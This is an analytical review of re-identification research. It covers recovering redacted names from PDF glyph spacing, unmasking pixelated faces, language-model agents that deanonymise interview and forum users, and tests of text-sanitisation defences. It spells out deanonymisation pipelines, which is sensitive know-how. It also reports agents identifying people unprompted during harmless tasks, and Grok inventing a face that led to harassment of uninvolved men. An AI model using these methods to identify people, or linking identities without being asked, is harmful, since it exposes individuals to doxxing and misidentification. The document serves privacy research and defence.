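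The review's averages are also hard to interpret, as its authors acknowledge. The confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74 per cent, and small studies with high success rates, such as one that identified 18 people out of 20, raise the average. The review also excluded attacks that identified nobody. However, it may understate the success of the AOL attack by counting it as 1 in 657,000, because the reporters needed only one person for their story and nobody knows how many others they could have found. A verified match proves that an attack can work, but to estimate how often it works, a researcher has to choose the targets at random beforehand and count the failures, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with their simulated attackers.

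The figure of 2 in 15,000 has a proper denominator, but it comes from a single test with one set of side knowledge. A patient's colleague who knows when and why she was ill might be far more likely to identify her. El Emam and colleagues also had a professional interest in the question. In *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics and that all four authors worked as consultants on de-identification. That does not make their count of attacks wrong, and their main conclusion was only that the evidence was too thin to judge the standards.

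*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) still relies on that single test, but also recommends that researchers work with the data in a secure environment that prevents them from bringing in other records to match. This restricts side knowledge directly, which removing columns cannot do. But the environment cannot keep out what a person or model already remembers, and language models have memorised parts of many public documents.

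### What a black box leaves behind

Redaction can fail even when it removes every letter of a name, because the positions of the surrounding words can reveal the name's width. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) studied this in PDF files. In most fonts, letters differ in width. In Times New Roman, an "m" is nearly three times as wide as an "i", while the words "martian", "templar" and "mineral" have exactly the same width. If the words on either side of a black box stay where they were, the size of the gap rules out any name of a different width.

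PDFs saved from Microsoft Word reveal more about redacted text. Word's on-screen letter widths differ slightly from those in the font file. When Word saves a PDF, it adds up these differences along each line and corrects for them by shifting letters, often by a few hundredths of a millimetre or less. A name early in the line contributes to that total and so affects the positions of visible letters after it. Redaction software that deletes the name often leaves those shifts in place.

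An attacker takes a list of possible names, lays out the line with each one and keeps those that reproduce every position exactly. Bland and colleagues simulated this for surnames in 10-point type. A surname carries 13.1 bits of uncertainty, allowing for how common each one is.

| Source of the document | Bits revealed, out of 13.1 | Correct guesses if all surnames are equally common | Correct guesses using real frequencies |
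|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width of the gap only | 7.8 | Under 1% | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 11% | 59% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 33% | 81% |

Redacted names were harder to recover from real documents. Bland and colleagues tested 769 redacted names in US government papers released under freedom of information law and in inspectors' reports, using a list of about 7 million names and forms of names. Only three had a unique match, and more than half had none. Among the redactions in the freedom of information papers that did have matches, a typical one had 494. In the abstract, they claim to have "effectively" undone hundreds of redactions, which is too strong. Their later advice to use the method to rule names out fits the results better. In two court documents where they could check the answer, the true name was among the candidates, but it was only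 the 14th most common of 24 in one and the 127th of 210 in the other.

A redacted name is much easier to identify when the list of suspects is short. The 494 names that fit, out of 7 million, are about one in 14,000. Suppose the attacker knows that the hidden person is one of 200 employees with fairly typical names. The chance that any of the other 199 also fits is then only about 1.4 per cent. Redacted country names are even easier to recover, because there are so few countries. In the simulations, an attacker using only the width of the gap could guess the country correctly 77 per cent of the time in Times New Roman, even if every country was equally likely.

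Some redactions cover text without removing it. Two of the 11 redaction tools that Bland and colleagues examined only drew a black rectangle over the text, which anyone could still copy. The researchers found 6,541 names exposed this way in US court documents.

Converting the page to an image rounds the gap's width to a whole number of dots. In one test with 235,560 names, this reduced the number of distinguishable widths from 2,017 to about 252 at 300 dots per inch, so each width fitted an average of about 930 names instead of 117. The shading at the edges of letters may reveal more than this calculation allows for. The safest method is to replace the name with a neutral word in the original document before creating the PDF. The layout then depends on that word and reveals nothing about the name, although the surrounding sentences still might.

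### Blurred pictures and invented faces

Pixelation is a form of aggregation that divides a picture into blocks and replaces each with its average colour. It hides text poorly because, as with a black box, an attacker who knows the font can test guesses, in this case by pixelating every possible character and comparing the results with the image. Bland and colleagues mention that Hill and others did this more systematically in 2016, using hidden Markov models to recover pixelated and blurred text. These models treat the letters as a sequence of hidden states and the obscured image as a series of observations. In the same year, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained neural networks to recognise people from pixelated and blurred photographs of their faces.

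Image models have improved greatly in the decade since those programs were written, but a better model cannot increase the number of averages in a pixelated picture. Pixelating a grey photograph of a face, 128 pixels square, into a grid of 16 by 16 blocks reduces 16,384 brightness values to 256 averages, and a vast number of different pictures fit those averages. Choosing one person from a list of 500, however, takes only about 9 bits, which 256 averages can easily supply. An attacker can therefore identify the person even when the original picture cannot be recovered, provided the person is on the list. A video gives the attacker more information, since the blocks cover different parts of the face as it moves.

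Programs that sharpen pictures have to add detail that the input lacks. PULSE, released in 2020, searches the faces that an image generator can produce for one that shrinks to the pixelated input. Details such as the shape of the eyes come from the pictures the generator learned from. Countless other faces would match the input just as well, so pixelating the result again and getting a match doesn't show whose face it is.

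A masked face is harder to reconstruct than a pixelated one, because the picture contains no averages of the hidden part. In January 2026 a masked US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent in a still from a video. The invented face spread together with the name Steve Grove, and people online attacked at least two men with that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of a Minneapolis newspaper. Neither was involved in the shooting, and journalists identified the agent as somebody else. NPR could not establish where the name came from, so it may not have come from the picture. PolitiFact confirmed that the images were fictional.

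Sharpening can also corrupt what the camera did record. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* compares a video frame with an AI-enhanced version. The software had turned the sole of a man's boot into something like a jagged rock and made an officer's head disappear behind another agent's hand. The enhanced picture looked clearer than the original, so a viewer without the video had no reason to doubt those details.

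A useful test is to run such a program several times from different random starting points. If it produces different faces that all fit the blurred picture, the details that differ are invented. Agreement between the runs is much weaker evidence that the details are real, because a program trained mostly on one kind of face may produce the same wrong face every time.

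## Language models identifying people from text without names

Removing names from ordinary writing used to give reasonable protection, because few people would work as hard to identify a stranger as the reporters who identified an AOL user from her searches. Language models can now do the reading and follow-up work for a few dollars.

Early research with these models focused on attribute inference, which means guessing a property of a person that the text does not state. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected comments by 520 Reddit users and had nine models guess facts such as each user's age, sex, income and location. In one example, someone complains about being stuck at a junction on the way to work, waiting to make a hook turn. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for hook turns.

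GPT-4's first guess matched the answer given by Staab and colleagues 85.5 per cent of the time. They had worked out the answers by reading the comments, and did not check them with the users. Unlike the models, they could also search the web and see which Reddit forum each comment came from. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could draw most of the conclusions a careful reader would, but it could not show whether GPT-4 can infer things that readers miss. The labelling took about 112 hours, and they estimate that GPT-4 was 240 times faster, which is under half an hour. Masking the places, dates and similar details that a commercial tool detected reduced GPT-4's accuracy on location only from 86 to 55 per cent.

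A few attributes are rarely enough to identify someone. Melbourne has roughly 30,000 women aged 47, and about 30 of them would have an occupation held by one person in 1,000. To narrow those 30 to one name, an attacker has to find another source that describes the same person and check that the two descriptions match.

### Scientists in redacted interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. In 125 of them, scientists described a recent research project. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 that mentioned published work. An agent, a language model that can run its own web searches, looked for publications that fitted each project and rated its confidence in each match. It matched seven interviews with "very high" confidence. Li checked these by hand and accepted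 six. The seventh scientist's project had probably not been published yet.

Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li matched six interviews, a quarter of those tried but only 5 per cent of all the interviews with scientists. Some matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which identifies the interviewee because it has a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors may only narrow the search to those authors. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

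Other researchers tried to identify people from the same interviews, with similar results. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran an agent on the transcripts of 33 of the scientists. It proposed names for 11, two of which the researchers rejected because they contradicted the transcripts. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six identities but could not tell whether these were the same six people Li had identified. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found 43 matches in the full set of 1,250 interviews.

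None of these researchers had a list of the real interviewees. When a transcript and a paper match on the methods, the timing and the make-up of the team, coincidence is unlikely, but a co-author might fit the transcript equally well. To measure how often an attack names the wrong person, researchers need cases where they already know who the person is.

### From a profile to a name in four stages

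Lermen and colleagues found such cases on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. They took 338 users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, deleting names, web addresses, usernames and other details that would directly identify the person, but keeping employers, interests, demographic details and even the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary.

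The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and left nearly all the rest unnamed, so its precision was 90 per cent. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. In two smaller tests on Reddit, it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Career discussions tend to be generic once the names of employers and projects are removed.

A web search is hard to analyse because outsiders don't know how the search engine ranks pages. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack that works on a fixed set of accounts. It starts with a person's LinkedIn profile and tries to find their account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

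1. Extract: a language model turns each account's posts, and each LinkedIn profile, into a short biography.
2. Search: a program converts each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then selects the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. Reason: one model picks the most likely of the 100 or rejects them all. If it picks one, a stronger model compares that account with the profile.
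4. Calibrate: the stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer wrong names but also misses more people.

They tested this on 987 people whose Hacker News accounts they knew, and measured recall, the share of them that the attack found.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
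| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

If an attacker will accept only one wrong name in every 100, embeddings alone are nearly useless, and the reasoning stage accounts for most of the success. (A later passage in the paper gives 33.0 per cent instead of 45.1 for what appears to be the same test.)

The classical figure overstates the improvement. Lermen and colleagues adapted the classical method from the attack on the Netflix ratings, which was designed for long lists of exact entries. Their version records only which of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, appear in each profile. A comparison using Reddit users' comments about films is fairer, because both methods started from the same lists of films, estimated ratings and dates. The full attack found 2.8 per cent of users at 99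 per cent precision, and the classical one found none. At 90 per cent precision, the full attack's recall was 3.1 per cent for users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1 per cent for those with ten or more in common.

### Larger crowds and missing people

An attacker on the open internet would face far more than 89,000 candidates. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 per cent precision was 68.3 per cent with 1,000 accounts and 55.2 per cent with all 89,000. Above about 100 accounts, it fell by roughly 9 percentage points for every tenfold increase. If that trend continued, recall would still be about 45 per cent with a million accounts. Nobody has tested this, but a gradual decline is plausible because, as with the Netflix ratings, identifying someone among ten times as many people takes only a little more information.

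The attacker may also be looking for an account that does not exist. Let π be the share of people who really have an account in the pool. Among them, the attack names the right account for a share T and a wrong one for a share F. Among everybody else, it names some account for a share N, and all of those are wrong. Lermen and colleagues give the precision as

πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Suppose T is 50 per cent, and F and N are both 1 per cent. The same attack then has a precision of 98 per cent if everybody has an account in the pool, 83 per cent if one person in ten does, and 33 per cent if one in 100 does, in which case most of the names it returns are wrong.

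An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold. To test this, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two profiles separated by a year and added 5,000 people with no matching profile. They calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find about 9 per cent of the people with matches, at 90 per cent precision. This requires the attack to falsely match only about one in a million people who have no matching profile, a rate that a test on 5,000 such people cannot establish. The estimate depends on the test having produced no false matches, because a single one would have reduced the calculated precision to about 4 per cent.

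The results also depend on whose accounts were tested. Somebody who links a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues agree that the edited profiles in their test are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people, so any name the attack returns is likely to be right. But precision, the share of returned names that are right, also depends on the number of right guesses. If the web agent still made 25 mistakes on 338 users who were more careful, but correctly identified only a tenth as many, more than half of the names it returned would be wrong.

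The 338 users' original profiles, with their links to LinkedIn, were also public, so a web search could have led the agent directly to the answer. The tests on fixed sets of accounts avoid this problem. Splitting one person's history in two also avoids relying on people who disclosed their identity, but the two halves are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

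### Repeating the Netflix and AOL attacks

Ko and colleagues tested whether general-purpose agents could repeat the attack on the Netflix ratings without a specially written program. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random and gave the agent a few ratings by one of them. Half the ratings were off by one star, and the dates were wrong by up to 21 days. The agent could write and run code but had no web access.

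| Ratings known | Classical method, allowing 14 days' error | Classical method, allowing 21 days' error | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With two ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the classical method, even in the version that allows for the full error in the dates. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse, and its results varied widely between the three samples of subscribers. Ko and colleagues found that it often left several candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose between them. Some of the gap may therefore arise because GPT-5 guesses more readily, since the score penalises wrong answers no more than missing ones. Picking one person out of 1,000 is also much easier than picking one out of the 480,189 in the original release.

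For the AOL searches, Ko and colleagues removed histories in which users had plainly identified themselves, for example by searching for their own names. They then chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access proposed names, and the researchers confirmed ten of them against public records. The rate of ten in 40 is a poor guide to AOL users in general, because the researchers picked histories that were rich in clues. But the matches do show that the reporters' success in 2006 could be repeated with users who had not searched for their own names.

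In another test, the researchers gave an agent ChatGPT logs with names, email addresses and file paths masked, and it identified one person. The logs came from a group with at most 12 possible users, so the researchers could check the name against a list of members. They could not do this for the AOL users or the interviewed scientists.

### Linking people without being asked

An agent may also identify someone while doing an ordinary task. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink to measure this. Each case has two invented tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, of which three describe people in broad terms and two contain rarer details that can single someone out.

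The researchers kept the tables the same and varied the request. In one case, the harmless version asked whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more. Another version asked the agent to find any customer who appeared in both tables, and a third named a customer to look for.

Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with 40 per cent for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and 13 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5's rate rose to 85 per cent when it was asked to find someone who appeared in both tables. Testing only whether an agent reveals hidden facts unprompted could therefore badly underestimate what it can infer.

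The harmless tasks gave the agents some reason to compare individuals, because every task required both tables. With ten records in each table, the pair is also easy to find. InferLink therefore shows that agents sometimes identify people without being asked, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with real data.

### Filling in the blanks

An attacker may restore the missing words in a redacted document before trying to identify anyone. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tried this on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the identifying details by hand. For each blank, a program retrieves related passages from a database, and a small language model uses them to propose the missing words. The program writes these words into the document before moving to the next blank.

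The order matters because the program uses each answer as evidence for the next, so whether it gets a date right may affect whether it finds the right news report. Charpentier and Lison therefore ran the attack in several orders, added up the probabilities the model gave to each proposed answer and chose the answer with the highest total. They also compared the ordinary model with a version that reasons step by step before answering. The table gives the share of blanks that each method restored exactly.

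| Method | General database | Database with the original judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, easiest blanks first | 12.1% | 42.8% |
| Ordinary model, combining several orders | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning model, easiest blanks first | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning model, combining several orders | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Better reasoning helped far more when the database contained the original judgments. With those available, the best method restored more than 80 per cent of direct identifiers such as names, compared with about 7 per cent using the general database. A model can sometimes work out a country or a year from context, but the facts of a case rarely determine the applicant's name.

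Both columns should be read with some caution. The general database included articles that a language model had written to summarise the original cases, so it contained some inside information. An attacker with the original judgments could score higher than 57.2 per cent by searching for the sentences left visible, finding the right judgment and copying out every missing word. The model was also small, with four billion parameters, and the reasoning version took about 25 times as long to run.

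### Side knowledge inside the model

Many of these experiments are hard to interpret because models memorise some of their training data. An agent that identifies a Hacker News user may have worked it out from clues, or the model may have been trained on the user's posts. Staab and colleagues looked for memorised Reddit comments in their data and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. Lermen and colleagues could not rule out memorisation, but giving the model more time to reason raised recall at 99 per cent precision from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent, which they take as evidence that memorisation alone does not explain the results.

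More recent work weakens that argument. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single piece of writing without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anybody's work. More reasoning raised Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8 to 38 per cent on Reddit users with whom it rated itself only a little familiar. The model had no outside source to consult, so reasoning can also help a model use what it learned in training.

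Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. But many of the reviewers had presumably published papers, and the subject of a review narrows the candidates to people who work on it. The model also named the right account for 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users.

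People who have published little are much harder to identify. Given 91 stories by unknown writers, Claude Opus 5.5 named none of the writers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that, in an informal test by the journalist Kelsey Piper, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her unpublished writing from about 150 words but could not identify people who had never published under their own names.

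An attacker who has private samples of someone's writing does not need a model that already has information about that person. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used people's past chatbot conversations to recognise their later, anonymous ones. The attack linked at least one conversation to the right person for about 50 to 75 per cent of users in the SWE-Chat collection, but for at most about 10 per cent in WildChat. In both, it wrongly accepted 10 per cent of outsiders as known users, which is far too high an error rate for searching a large population.

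### Lower cost or new abilities

Lermen and colleagues argue that models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also recognise and do not necessarily surpass human investigators, but have lowered the cost. At $4 a profile, an attacker could try 10,000 accounts for $40,000, but could afford hours of a human investigator's time for only a few important targets. The lower cost alone removes much of the protection that ordinary users had from being too unimportant to investigate.

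Most of the evidence fits this view, partly because of how researchers collected it. Staab and colleagues scored the models against answers that people had already worked out. Li accepted a match only after checking it by hand, and Ko and colleagues did the same for the AOL users. Tests like these cannot detect an inference that no person could make or verify.

The anonymous reviews are a better test, because the researchers knew who wrote them. A colleague might recognise one reviewer's opinions or phrasing, but an investigator probably could not name more than half of the people who wrote 15,000 reviews from memory. Desai and colleagues did not test people on the same reviews, so this is a guess. The clues may also be hard for people to see. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus 4.7 Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that Claude's reasons for naming Piper were often wrong,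 and that when it misidentified her friends' writing, it sometimes named other people in the same circle. A writer who removed only the details the model mentioned might still be recognisable.

For a designer, where a model's side knowledge comes from matters as much as how well the model reasons. In Wen and Li's tests, some models identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people behind invented interviews even without searching the web. A designer can roughly gauge the risk by asking a model how familiar a person's name is. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, compared with 92 per cent of stories by people it rated as well known.

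## Tests of methods for sanitising text

People who release interviews, medical notes or chat logs usually want readers to learn from them without identifying the people described. Removing names is not enough against a language model that can search the web, so researchers have tested ways of changing more of the text.

Suppose an interviewee says, "I'm Maria Keller, and I've run the only bat hospital in Leeds since 2019." The main methods might change the sentence as follows:

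| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Masking with placeholders | I'm [PERSON], and I've run the only bat hospital in [PLACE] since [DATE]. |
| Realistic surrogates | I'm Anna Brook, and I've run the only bat hospital in Hull since 2016. |
| Masking, then paraphrase | [PERSON] here. I've been in charge of [PLACE]'s one bat hospital since [DATE]. |
| False attributes | I'm [PERSON], and I've run the only owl hospital in Hull since 2016. |
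| Rewriting against a simulated attacker | I've worked with animals for several years. |

Masking software looks for named entities, such as people, places and dates. Surrogates can help hide real names that the software misses, because readers may take them for invented ones too. Differentially private rewriting, which the table leaves out, replaces words at random but favours replacements that fit the context.

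Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) introduced adversarial anonymisation in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. A language model simulates an attacker by guessing the writer's age, location and other attributes from the text. A model then rewrites the text to defeat those guesses, and the two steps repeat. In tests with 13 models, this method protected privacy better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful.

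### Interviews with known identities

Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the people in its published interviews, so Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a collection of 822 invented interviews based on real people. They chose people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and linked to web pages about themselves. Language models extracted facts from those pages and wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers removed all personal names and details that pointed directly to the speaker, such as the name of a company the speaker had founded. Thirty people who judged a mix of invented and real interviews could not tell them apart.

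Wen and Li then asked language models to name the interviewees, allowing up to ten web searches each and blocking the original Reddit sessions. They tested 15 configurations, which differed in the model, how much it reasoned and whether it could search. The best five identified 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the interviewees. The three that identified 15 to 28 per cent without searching all used models that anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash).

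Finding the right web page was the main difficulty. No configuration retrieved the interviewee's name in more than 53 per cent of cases, but when the name appeared in the search results, the models gave the right answer 91 per cent of the time. The models' confidence ratings also helped to identify correct answers. For six configurations, counting only high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent.

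More than half the interviewees were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and all of them had publicised themselves online, so these figures do not describe the general public. Even within this group, a configuration on average confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of the professors but only 6 per cent of the actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are easy to look up and often identify one person, while many actors share the credits of each film.

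To test defences, Wen and Li drew 143 interviews from those that at least one of 12 configurations had already identified. This is why accuracy starts much higher than in the full set:

| Defence | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
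| Paraphrasing the identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Redacting the identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False attributes | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the model to protect privacy | 0 | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The last column is a better measure of the risk, because an attacker can choose the best model. The average includes weak configurations, such as GPT-4.1 Mini without web search, which identified only 11 per cent of the interviewees even with no defence.

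The interviews contained no personal names, so masking had little left to remove. Its poor result shows that a combination such as a job, a project and a period of years can still identify someone after masking, but not that masking raw text is useless.

Wen and Li looked for such combinations by giving a model the attackers' search queries and some of their reasoning, and having it mark the passages that gave people away. They used its answers to train a smaller model to mark passages in new interviews. Redacting those passages cut the attackers' average accuracy by more than half. However, the test used the same attackers whose searches had provided the training data, and a different attacker might use other clues.

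False attributes worked about as well with a third as much editing. But several reasoning models detected that an altered detail contradicted the rest of the interview, treated it as a transcription error and still identified the right person. This method also puts false statements into the interviews, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to study them.

The privacy instruction produced the lowest average, but it did not change the interviews. It was a request to the attacking model not to identify anyone, which an attacker can leave out. Some models also did not follow it, and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it.

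A model that follows the instruction may still find the name in its searches. Under the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody in its answers, but the interviewee's name appeared in its search results for 62 per cent of the interviews. Of all the responses that withheld a name, 37 per cent came after a search that had retrieved the correct one, and 58 per cent still described the person in some detail. To prevent an agent from finding out who somebody is, a designer therefore has to check its searches as well as its answers.

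### Removing names from letters and e-mails

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger protection. The team tested software on German cardiology letters, European court judgments, news and other texts in three languages, and e-mails from the energy company Enron. The software replaced any phrase that at least one of 13 detectors flagged as an identifier. The detectors caught over 99 per cent of the words in people's names in the letters, judgments and e-mails, and 94 per cent in the news collection.

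They then tried to undo the replacement by frequency matching. The software always replaces a given name with the same surrogate, so the attacker assumes that a common surrogate stands for a common real name. The attack used a public list of name frequencies and recovered no identities. The only names it got right were ones the detectors had missed and left in the text.

A linkage attack compares the words around a name in one set of e-mails with the words around each of 3,697 known people in another. It ranked the right person first for 71.98 per cent of queries on the original e-mails and 0.93 per cent after replacement. An attacker who trained on labelled examples reached 3.94 per cent. Random guessing would succeed 0.03 per cent of the time, so some information about identity survived.

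This protection damaged the text by also replacing words that were not identifiers, about 38 per cent of them in the e-mails and 13 per cent in the letters. The linkage attack depends on surrounding words, so this damage may explain part of the attack's failure. Requiring two detectors to agree damages the text less, but in the e-mails it caught only 83 per cent of the words in names. Under this rule, the untrained attack's success rate rose to 5.09 per cent, and the number of names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816.

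Maier and colleagues found that linkage succeeded for only 2.73 per cent of queries on the cardiology letters even before they replaced anything, partly because most people appear in a single letter. They conclude that the near-zero rate afterwards is due more to the collection than to the protection. The researchers had also inserted invented names into the letters, which were already de-identified, and left dates unchanged even though dates can help identify a patient. Small failures also accumulate across a person's records. The detectors missed only one patient's name, but 13.3 per cent of patients still had an identifier in their letters.

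These results are compatible with those of AgentDoxx. Maier and colleagues measured how well software removes names, while Wen and Li measured what a reasoner can work out once the names are gone. The attackers also had very different side knowledge. Frequency matching uses a list of names, and linkage uses other e-mails from the same collection, whereas the AgentDoxx agents could search the web and use what they learned in training. Discharge letters also use much the same words for every patient, while each AgentDoxx interview describes one person's career and draws on public web pages about that person.

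### Surrogates or placeholders

Maier and colleagues also tried an attack that draws on a language model's memory. They gave the model a sanitised text with one name marked and asked which of ten people the name referred to, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Collection | Correct with surrogates | Correct with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| News and other texts, widely copied | 29.0% | 63.0% |
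| Court judgments, public | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| Cardiology letters, restricted access | 8.5% | 12.0% |

The pattern suggests that the model had memorised some of the published texts. Surrogates interfere with recall of the real person by pointing the model towards somebody else, which placeholders don't do. But an attacker who can locate the surrogates can replace them with placeholders. When the researchers did this to the judgments and the news collection, the text exactly matched the placeholder version. The extra protection from surrogates therefore depends on the attacker not thinking of this step.

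Whether surrogates or placeholders make the text more useful depends on the task. Maier and colleagues found that software for recognising names needs realistic names, while software that sorts passages by section of a letter made fewer errors with placeholders. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that replaces personal details in a chatbot query before it leaves the user's computer and restores them in the reply. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, queries with surrogates scored 94.85 per cent and queries with placeholders 81.59 per cent. In a trial with 100 queries, a language model recovered none of the original details behind surrogates and 1.53 per cent of those behind placeholders. The trial tested only the recovery of particular values, such as a name or an address, and not whether an attacker could work out who the user was from the rest of the query.

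A false name or attribute can also lead an attacker to a real person who has nothing to do with the text. Wen and Li point out that this moves the harm to someone else, so a test should count wrong identifications as well as right ones.

### How much information remains

An attacker who already knows something about a person may want to find that person's record and read the rest. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this attack. They broke each record into short factual claims, reworded three of them, and had a search program use those three to look for the matching record in the sanitised data. A language model then judged how much of the original information the retrieved record contained.

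The program found the right medical record 92 per cent of the time when the records were unsanitised, 79 per cent after Microsoft's Azure tool had removed personal information, and 54 per cent after adversarial anonymisation. Records that GPT-4o had sanitised and paraphrased shared few phrases with the originals but still revealed 67 per cent of the information, so counting changed words would have made them seem safer than they were.

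The paper's main result is that 74 per cent of the information was still available after the Azure tool sanitised the records, but untouched records scored only 85 per cent on the same scale. Much of what remained was symptoms and test results, which are the reason for sharing medical records. The records were also patient descriptions from exam questions. The result on finding records is more worrying, because it means somebody who knows three facts about a patient can usually discover the others.

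Xin and colleagues also trained a small language model with differential privacy to write artificial records. Even at ε = 1,024, these records revealed only about 10 per cent of the information. However, a model that used them to answer the exam questions was right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when it had no patient record.

### Rewriting against attackers that search

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared several methods on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, each of which an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. They attacked the sanitised versions with three language models that could search the web. To measure usefulness, they had another model check how many pairs of a fact about the interviewee and a finding from the interview could still be recovered.

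| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking named entities | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |

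AURA, the researchers' own method, first has a model with web search look for unusual details that could identify the interviewee. It adds these to eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation, and uses adversarial anonymisation to locate the passages that reveal any of them. It then writes several replacements for only those passages and picks the most private version, breaking ties by how much information each version keeps.

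When AURA considered only the eight standard attributes, the attackers identified about 11 interviewees on average, the same as with adversarial anonymisation. The privacy gain therefore seems to come from searching for unusual details. In that comparison AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the information, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 12.7, so the true advantage could be negligible. The researchers had no confirmation from the interviewees that the original matches were right.

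In the differentially private method, ε applies to each token, which is a word or part of a word. At ε = 10 per token, a 1,000-token interview has a total ε of 10,000 under basic composition, which provides almost no privacy guarantee for the interview as a whole. The attackers failed at this setting because the rewriting had destroyed the text.

Adversarial anonymisation works best with large models, so users often have to send the unsanitised text to the company that runs one. Small models on the user's own computer avoid this, but Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, found that these models delete a lot of harmless detail. The simulated attacker reports clues that aren't there, and the rewriting step removes text to deal with them. The researchers' solution is to have the model check each guess against the text before changing anything, since small models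 are better at checking a claim than at producing one.

### Protecting everyone in the text

A court judgment or an e-mail usually mentions several people, and a method that protects one may expose the others. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, therefore listed what a reader could infer about each person in 144 court judgments and 531 invented online posts. If Oᵢ is the number of facts that a reader could infer about person i from the original, and Aᵢ is the number that an attacker can still infer after sanitising, the share protected is

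1 − (Σ Aᵢ / Σ Oᵢ), adding up over all the people in the text

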